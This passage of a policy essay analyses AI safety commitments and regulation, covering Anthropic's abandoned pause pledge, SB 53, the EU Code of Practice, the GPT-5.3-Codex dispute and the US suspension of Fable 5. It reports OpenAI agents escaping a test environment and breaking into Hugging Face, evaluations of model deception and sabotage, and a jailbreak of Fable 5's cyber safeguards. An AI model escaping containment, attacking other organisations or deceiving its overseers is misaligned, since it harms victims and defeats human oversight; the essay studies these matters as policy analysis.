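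Williams and Freund also list drawbacks of Anthropic's retreat from its original policy. A pledge makes releasing a dangerous model more damaging to a company's reputation, and a pause would have been a credible warning that might have led others to act. They doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while defending the release would have the same effect. Other companies copied the original policy and may now copy the retreat without publishing such reports. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have made more promises that placed little burden on it, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

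### The promise people relied on

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep the pledge, but complains that people made decisions based on it. In a public comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Oliver Habryka, a prominent member of the LessWrong forum, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka nevertheless thinks Anthropic should never have published the policy and was right to abandon it. Ruben Bloom, another critic, says employees first reassured him that Anthropic would not push forward the most advanced AI, and later pointed to the policy instead.

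Much of this evidence consists of people's memories of private conversations. Karnofsky says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what and who changed their plans as a result. Hubinger's written comments are public, but he says he was describing where the policy's lines were, not promising that Anthropic would never move them.

The most persuasive testimony comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who considers version 3.0 an improvement. He concedes that much of the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound far more rigid than they were. He calls this poor judgement and says he shares responsibility for it. His admission supports the charge that Anthropic benefited from a misleading impression, but it does not show that anyone intended to deceive.

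The critics also disagree with GovAI about how much the old exception had already weakened the pledge. Williams and Freund were less worried about losing the pledge because the exception made it conditional. Mowshowitz replies that the exception applied when another developer went first and Anthropic would add only a little risk, whereas the company is now prepared to cross a threshold first. The wording of the 2024 exception supports him, except that it also applied when a rival was about to cross. Under Version 3.0, Anthropic is still expected to delay if it has a clear lead, so the change mainly frees it to proceed when it is level with rivals or narrowly ahead.

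Chris Painter of METR raised a different concern in an interview with TIME, which Mowshowitz quotes. Under the old policy, reaching a threshold could temporarily stop development. Painter fears that without such a threshold, danger could increase gradually, with no single moment that alarms people.

### When pausing alone helps

A simple game with invented numbers shows why reasonable people disagree about a unilateral pause. Developers A and B each choose whether to pause or proceed. If both proceed, A's models add 4 points of risk to the world and B's add 6, for a total of 10. A developer that pauses adds none.

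Each company earns 6 points if both proceed and 3 if both pause, because a pause delays income. If only one proceeds, it earns 10 and the other earns nothing. Each company then subtracts half the total risk from its earnings, since a catastrophe would harm it too.

The table includes two versions of a pause by A alone. In one, B's models remain as risky as before. In the other, B takes over A's customers and influence, becomes less careful, and adds 12 points of risk instead of 6.

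| Choices | Total risk | A's pay-off | B's pay-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both proceed | 10 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Only A pauses, and B's risk stays the same | 6 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Only A pauses, and B's risk doubles | 12 | 0 − 6 = −6 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Only B pauses | 4 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Both pause | 0 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 − 0 = 3 |

Each company does better by proceeding, whatever the other does. Without an agreement, both proceed and get 1 point each, although both would prefer the 3 points from a joint pause. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

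Let *a* be the risk A adds by proceeding, and *d* the extra risk B adds because A has paused. If only A pauses, the total risk falls only if *d* < *a*. Here *a* is 4. If B's behaviour does not change, *d* is 0 and the total falls from 10 to 6, while A sacrifices 4 points. If B's risk doubles from 6 to 12, *d* is 6, so A sacrifices even more and the total rises to 12.

Much of the dispute over version 3.0 is about the size of *d*. Anthropic's fear of handing the lead to less careful developers implies a large *d*, as does its claim that it would lose its ability to do safety research. Amodei adds that a leading company can raise standards at other companies. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

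But Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If A's progress drives B to hurry, a pause by A could make B safer, and *d* would be negative. Mowshowitz objects on these grounds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic's strategy leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. Nobody has measured *d*, and it probably varies. It should be small when A is so far ahead that B cannot catch up during the pause. This is a good reason for Anthropic to have kept a duty to delay when it has a clear lead.

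Now suppose A promises to pause as long as B does. B gets 3 points if it pauses but only 1 if it proceeds, because A will then proceed too. B therefore has a reason to pause, which it did not have when A offered to pause regardless of what B did.

This works only if B believes the promise. Once B has paused, A could raise its pay-off from 3 to 8 by secretly proceeding. Either A must lose more than 5 points for breaking the promise, or B must be able to detect the breach and resume work quickly, which would leave both with 1. Outside inspectors could make the promise more credible than any wording could.

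A conditional promise also fails with a rival that does not care about the risk. Such a company would proceed, because it would get 6 points for proceeding and 3 for pausing. Karnofsky believes the industry includes companies like this. He argues that the industry does not currently face a prisoner's dilemma, because some developers not far behind would treat another company's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, only an outside force such as law could stop those developers.

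Anthropic's old and new policies both depend on what competitors are doing, but they differ in what Anthropic may do when it doesn't know. Under the old policy, Anthropic was supposed to keep its strict safeguards unless it could point to a careless competitor. Under the new one, it may proceed unless it has strong evidence that it is well ahead or that its competitors are careful. Since developers seldom know much about one another's unreleased models, this difference could change the outcome in many cases.

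### What a revisable promise is still worth

Karnofsky rejects the idea that Anthropic can change its policy whenever it likes. He began arguing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took a year. Employees could follow much of that process. Thomas says Anthropic's staff had wide access to early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. But the public learned of the change only when it took effect. A fixed period between publishing a change and putting it into effect would be a small burden and would let critics respond while the board could still change its mind.

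Anthropic did give the public one useful kind of notice by announcing the change more than eight months before it concluded that it had met its research threshold. Mowshowitz thinks this was far better than quietly rewriting the policy just before a release.

Anthropic abandoned the commitment despite the embarrassment, and it still faces criticism for doing so. In October 2026, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the abandoned commitment in a list of decisions that made him question what the company stood for. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei answered at length with his own list of sacrifices the company had made, including a delay to the Mythos model and strict filters on biology. A company that expects to defend its record in public has some reason to keep its next promise. That reason is weaker if everyone already expects the company to break the promise,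 and Mowshowitz now asks Anthropic to write "intending" instead of "committed".

Outsiders can also compare an old promise with a company's later conduct. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording and target dates of completed or changed goals. One goal was for Anthropic to be at least as good at finding ways around its weapons filters as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027, completed the goal on 6 October 2026 and reported this on 19 October. Readers can confirm that the company did not quietly move the deadline or lower the target, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

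Comparisons are harder when the evidence is secret. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" from METR's November study of its research pace, and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

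## Laws that hold developers to their own documents

Since 1 January 2026, a large AI developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework can owe a penalty to the State of California under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Before then, a company that broke its own safety policy risked little beyond its reputation. The Act requires each large developer to set its own danger thresholds, publish them in a framework, follow the framework and report on its models. It does not set a level of danger at which a developer must hold back a model.

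SB 53 followed a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, that would have required safety tests of some models before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed the earlier bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 built on what companies already did. Its preamble, in the copy of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), notes that major developers had made frameworks an industry practice but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. Holding companies to their own frameworks spares legislators from writing technical thresholds into a statute, where they would soon be out of date, but it also makes the strictness of the law depend on what each company writes.

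### What California requires

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and it is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about their models, report serious incidents and not mislead people about catastrophic risk, but only large ones have to write a framework.

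The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reviews its safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company, secures unreleased weights, and manages the risk that a model in internal use gets around oversight. A company cannot leave out a difficult subject on the list, but the act sets no minimum for what the company must promise. For example, a developer has to explain its approach to outside assessment, but the act does not specify how many assessments it needs or what they must find.

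The act then requires the company to "comply with" its framework, which makes the company's promises legally binding. A company that has promised not to release a model at level X without safeguard Y must hold back any such model that lacks the safeguard, but a company that has promised only to weigh the relevant evidence just has to weigh it.

A large developer must also publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model before or when it deploys the model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps the company took under its framework. A system card that contains this information is enough. No official has to approve the report. It is mainly useful after launch, when the state and outside critics can compare it with the framework.

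The act does not require this report for models that only a company's staff use, because it defines deployment as making a model available to third parties. That definition also excludes access that a developer gives mainly for development or testing. A large developer must instead send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so only officials can compare them with what the company says in public.

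A developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises company lawyers to define "discover" for themselves, since the act doesn't define it and the deadline depends on it.

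The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Tampering with a model's weights, stealing them, or losing control of a model counts only if someone is injured or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage, also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

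When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the attack fell outside the act's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report that The Next Web cites. OpenAI disclosed its part anyway. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so the deception provision was probably the only one that could have applied. A regulator would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI itself, which is different from showing that they escaped a test environment.

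Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new text and a justification. The act does not require advance notice, so a company could perhaps loosen a rule, release a model under the looser version and explain the change weeks later. The state could reply that the company had to follow its published framework until it published another, but the act does not settle which version applies in the meantime. Anthropic's policy does not allow such a gap.

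SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The ban also covers statements made outside the framework, so a company could break it in a blog post or a system card.

Outsiders can rarely see whether a company follows its rules on internal use, so the state may depend on employees to report a breach. The act protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share the reports with officers and directors at least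 every quarter.

Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty. The amount depends on the violation's severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The act does not explain how to count violations when, for example, staff use a model for three months without a promised safeguard. The enforcement clause provides for fines and does not mention an order to withdraw a model.

### The European Union's duty to justify a release

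Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, whatever they have promised. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet the duty. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

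The Code's chapter on safety and security requires each signatory to write a framework, give it to the Commission's AI Office and put it into practice. The company must define measurable tiers of risk and explain when it would consider a risk acceptable. Its duties continue after release. METR (2025) wrote a framework document that cites the Code and has sections on monitoring after release, independent outside assessors, readiness for serious incidents and who inside the company is responsible for each risk.

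Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory may continue developing a model, put it on the market or use it only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must first take steps to make them acceptable, such as adding safeguards, restricting the release or withdrawing the model. The company applies criteria it wrote, as it does in California, but it has to defend them to a regulator, who can object that they fall short of the Act.

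The company must explain in a Model Report why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine its reasoning. The report is due by the time the company places the model on the EU market, but the Code allows up to 15 more working days for the full version if the AI Office already has an interim one.

OpenAI promises such a justification in its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it wrote for regulators. It also promises to decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not update a report if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model qualifies under the Code as similarly safe or safer. The second exception could apply fairly often to a company that releases a new model about every ten weeks.

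The public learns less from the Code than from SB 53. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critic's response to a letter about AI regulation, objects that the Code mostly provides information to regulators and customers who ask for it and makes public disclosure optional. It argues that accepting the Code as a substitute for a law like SB 53 would therefore sacrifice democratic accountability. But a company can give a regulator details about weapons or security that it could not safely publish.

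Companies have had these duties since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and run its own evaluation of a model. It can also require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 operations |
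| Standard for release | The company's own framework | A legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risk; signatories must find the risk acceptable |
| Report at release | Published, with summaries of the risk assessments | Given to the AI Office, with reasons for accepting the risk |
| Enforcer | The state attorney general | The European Commission |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

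The difference between the California and European fines could change a company's decision about when to launch a model. Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue expects to lose $20 million if it delays a model for two weeks to finish a promised safeguard. If it launches on time and California proves a single violation, it pays at most $1 million. The European maximum would be $600 million (3 percent of revenue), so a chance of about 3.3 percent of paying that amount has the same expected cost as the delay.

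These figures are invented, and they leave out legal costs and damage to the company's reputation. A regulator may also impose far less than the maximum penalty. But the figures suggest SB 53 has to work mainly through publicity and the embarrassment of breaking the law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act drops this ban and largely follows California's approach, requiring developers to publish a framework and follow it. It is stricter than California's law in some respects, giving developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creating an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million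 for later ones.

Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. They address a weakness in California's SB 53, under which the state relies heavily on a company's own account of whether it followed its framework. Wiener's 2024 bill originally had a section on third-party audits, but SB 53 does not. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that he expects such provisions could return under the state's next governor.

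In September 2026, California passed two laws on who may audit AI systems. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors who check compliance with state law will have to register from 2029. Newsom later brought some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or take a job in which a financial interest could impair their judgement. Developers still do not have to hire an auditor, although an audit can help reduce their legal liability.

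### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public test of SB 53 came five weeks after it took effect, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework and therefore the law.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its main cyber tests. These measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws, attack web applications consistently, and carry out a whole operation on a simulated network. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but classified it that way as a precaution because it could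 not rule this out.

The dispute is about what follows from that classification. A table in the Preparedness Framework lists the risks and safeguards for each threshold in separate columns. For High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protection "meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. The risks column says that models able to bypass OpenAI's technical limits could compromise its ability to manage every other risk. But that warning begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough to complete something like a cyberattack.

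The Midas Project read the safeguards column as requiring safeguards as soon as OpenAI classified a model as High. It claimed that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before deployment. The rule concerns internal use, so any breach would have occurred when OpenAI's staff began using the model on a large scale, whether or not customers received it.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. In the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions. It told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests, that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this, and that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

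The Midas Project's reading is the more natural one, because the column that lists what OpenAI requires contains no condition about autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The table's layout does give OpenAI's reading some support, since the safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines" and the only risk in that row that involves a misaligned model is the one that depends on autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had noted the uncertainty much earlier, in April 2025, when it listed these safeguards as a consequence of High cyber capability and added the word "probably".

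Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to know whether the model had long-range autonomy. It admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes command-line tasks. Mowshowitz reports in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3 percent on TerminalBench 2.0, compared with 64 percent for its predecessor. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found that the model was still producing new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis.

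Neither result shows that the model could complete an attack by itself, which might also involve deceiving people, but together they make it hard to be confident that it could not. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI should have treated the model as autonomous until it could rule this out, as it had done with cyber capability. OpenAI's framework did not clearly require this, because it classed autonomy as a research category and set no threshold for it. Both abilities were uncertain, and OpenAI read the rule as depending on both, but it was cautious only about cyber capability.

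OpenAI had some protection in place. It had been monitoring its staff's use of models such as GPT-5.3-Codex for five months, and it believed the results suggested that the models had a low tendency to misbehave. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert deception but a greater ability to sabotage AI research than in earlier models. But OpenAI's monitoring reviewed activity only afterwards, and the company conceded that this would not have been adequate for the formal safeguards report its framework requires. If the duty applied, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that it had met it.

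SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but does not mention failure to follow the framework. OpenAI could therefore have broken the law by honestly misreading its own framework, although a court might consider the violation less severe and set a lower penalty.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, no ruling or penalty over the release was publicly known. OpenAI does not appear to have published the clearer wording, so its staff and its critics can still read the rule differently.

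### The incentive to promise less

If OpenAI had never promised misalignment safeguards for internal use, the Midas Project could not have accused it of breaking that promise. Much of the evidence against OpenAI also came from its own descriptions of the limits of its tests and monitoring. Mowshowitz, who believes OpenAI violated its framework, acknowledges that the law punishes the company for making good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. A cautious lawyer could conclude that a company should promise only what it is certain to do.

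Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thinks SB 53 is easy to comply with because it requires little more than that a company adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it when necessary. His group argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before releasing the model. That criticism is fair, but it also shows how little the law does to hold a company to a demanding promise. A company that expects to miss a safeguard deadline can remove the requirement, publish a justification and launch.

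Several parts of the law limit how far a company can weaken its commitments. Its framework still has to address all ten subjects, and a poor justification for a change may attract criticism. A company that sells in the EU also has to meet the AI Act's standard, whatever it promises in its framework.

It is hard to tell how much the incentive has already changed what companies write. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons. The pledge may also have carried little risk under SB 53, because Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from its compliance documents.

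OpenAI separated its documents in a similar way in May 2026, three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. It designated the new Frontier Governance Framework as its SB 53 framework and as the public summary of the framework it needs under the EU Code. It kept the Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
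|---|---|---|
| Harm it aims to prevent | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Release | No release at High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | No release above an acceptable level of risk until further measures sufficiently minimise it |
| Highest cyber level | Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Tier 3: almost the same definition, but no stated duty to halt |
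| Internal use | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale use at High cyber capability | Applies to internal models "in some cases"; the rule on misalignment safeguards is absent |
| Harmful manipulation | Outside the framework | Included, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory |

OpenAI says it has two documents because they serve different purposes. The Preparedness Framework is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and includes practices that go beyond the law, so its definitions can differ from the legal ones. OpenAI said when announcing the new document that it applies relevant parts of the older approach to specific regulatory obligations.

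This explanation is reasonable, because California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at a much lower level of harm than OpenAI's, and the EU Code covers manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from its own framework. A single document would have to use both sets of definitions, and OpenAI's lawyers would have to review every change to its research practices as a change to a legal text. OpenAI must also show any material update of the new framework to the Safety and Security Committee.

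The two most disputed rules, the duty to halt development at the Critical level and the duty to add misalignment safeguards for internal use, are now outside the Frontier Governance Framework, the document that OpenAI names as its framework under SB 53. If OpenAI breached either rule, it could argue that SB 53 requires it to follow only that document. The attorney general could respond that OpenAI wrote that the framework and the older document containing the rules "together describe" its practices, and that the framework refers readers to the older document for details of how OpenAI approves deployments. It is uncertain which argument a court would accept.

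The Preparedness Framework still has some legal weight, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI told the public that it halts development at the Critical level while planning to continue, the attorney general could sue over the statement. A case would be harder to win if OpenAI meant what it wrote and later failed to do it.

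### What has and has not been enforced

This question became more pressing after the Hugging Face attack. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Calvin and Johnston both thought an unreleased OpenAI model had met the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical cyber capability. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have adequate safeguards before it continued. He was asking about the duty to halt, which the framework OpenAI wrote for SB 53 does not contain.

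Officials have put pressure on OpenAI in other ways. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) joined counterparts from other states in a letter criticising the company for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. In November, California sued OpenAI over safety failures, as ITPro reported. The state can bring such a case without relying on SB 53, because that law adds to a company's duties under other laws. OpenAI also has obligations under its 2025 agreement with California's attorney general.

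No fine is publicly known under SB 53 or under the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models. This is weak evidence that companies have complied, because the Commission had held its powers for only four months by early December and California's attorney general does not comment on investigations. New York's law was not yet in force. A federal law could also pre-empt SB 53.

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the act. According to The Next Web, it proposed in August 2026 that developers be required to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. The rule would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, as happened at Hugging Face. Calvin welcomed the request because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release. But California's legislative session was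 almost over, and OpenAI did not say whether it would adopt the rule voluntarily if the amendment failed.

In September, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must publish one on reports from employees. Both will contain only anonymised, combined information, so readers may learn how many problems were reported to the state but not which companies had them.

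## Government testing and government power to block a release

Congress has not passed a law that lets a federal official approve or refuse a new AI model. Company frameworks, and the state laws that enforce them, leave the developer to judge whether its model is safe enough to release. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but developers do not need its approval before launch. In June 2026 the US government invited developers to submit models for testing before release, and ten days later it used export law to force a new model off the market.

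### Voluntary access for the government

President Trump signed the order on testing, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. In the opening of the order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he wrote that the United States refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". He had cancelled the signing of an earlier version because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

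The rejected draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that the signed order allows up to 30. This period comes before the developer gives the model to "trusted partners", outside organisations that get early access so they can strengthen their defences. Developers may choose these partners with the government, as Mondaq explains, so officials can influence who gets a model first as well as when.

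The order covers only models that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates as "covered frontier models", using tests of cyber ability that may be classified. The administration finished its testing framework by early August and went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

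Outsiders do not know the thresholds, the covered models or the trusted partners. Neither the government nor a company has to disclose the results of a review, or even that one took place. Sam Altman chose to say that OpenAI had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive", but the public cannot tell whether the review changed anything about the release.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published test can end up in a model's training data, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench, and details of what a model can attack could help attackers. But these reasons do not apply to procedures, such as how a company can dispute a finding. The Next Web argues that the secret thresholds and the 30-day window amount to a gate that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge. Companies outside the select group also cannot prepare for a standard they have never seen,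 and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the secrecy.

A company may also find it hard to refuse a voluntary request. In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI delayed the full public launch, though it did not think this kind of process should become "the long-term default" (Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Altman said he had no quarrel with extensive safety testing but did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers" (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). When he said this, Anthropic's two newest models were largely offline on government orders, so OpenAI had a recent example of what the administration could do.

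### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic had released those two models on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters against requests that could help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence from his department. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order applied to foreigners living in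 the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers on a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration held that Amazon had raised its concerns and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

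Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read code and fix any flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported Anthropic's later tests of other models on the same tasks. Three less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. Every model tested, even Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale and ran these tests itself, but it named the models, so other researchers with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

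Government testing before release did not prevent the dispute. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers worked with Anthropic and together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But Anthropic and the government had not agreed on what should happen if somebody found a narrower jailbreak after release, which Anthropic had warned was likely.

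On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

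It is unclear how much the new filter influenced Lutnick's decision. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which he wrote that he was lifting the restrictions after Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He could restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Fable 5 thus went back on sale under conditions like those of a licence, although no statute sets out such a licence for AI models.

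### Whether access counts as an export

Lutnick used a procedure that lets the Commerce Department confidentially notify one company that it now needs a licence to export something. He cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, and a statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the order went well beyond the rule, because it covered foreign nationals from every country. Lutnick also did not specify in the letter which military uses the models made possible.

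The essay mainly questions whether access to Fable 5 counts as an "export". Under the rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, but only if the company "releases" the technology to that person. A Fable 5 user types a request and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. The department said in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls.

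The department could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But according to the essay, engineers can also, with difficulty, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the rules still do not treat sharing that program with a foreigner inside the country as an export.

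Other legal routes look no easier. Commerce could have put model weights on its list of controlled items, but in 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for them. The Treasury has broader powers over transactions with foreigners, but Congress has barred it from using them to restrict "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order partly on this ground in a lawsuit filed on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

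The best argument for a power of this kind is that the government can use it quickly. Lutnick's letter came three days after the launch, and if the jailbreak had let ordinary criminals attack hospitals or banks, a process lasting months would have been useless. But nobody had to show beforehand that the danger was that serious, and by Anthropic's account the government had given it only verbal evidence by the time the models were shut down. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because no company can prevent every jailbreak. It supports a government power to block unsafe models, provided that a statute sets a transparent process "grounded in technical facts".

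There was no agreed way to judge the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover it. Such a scale might not have settled the Fable 5 dispute. By Anthropic's account, the technique added almost nothing, so it would score low on the first criterion, but it was also simple to use and probably easy to find, so it would score higher on the last two. The outcome would depend on how officials weighed the four scores and what total justified a suspension.

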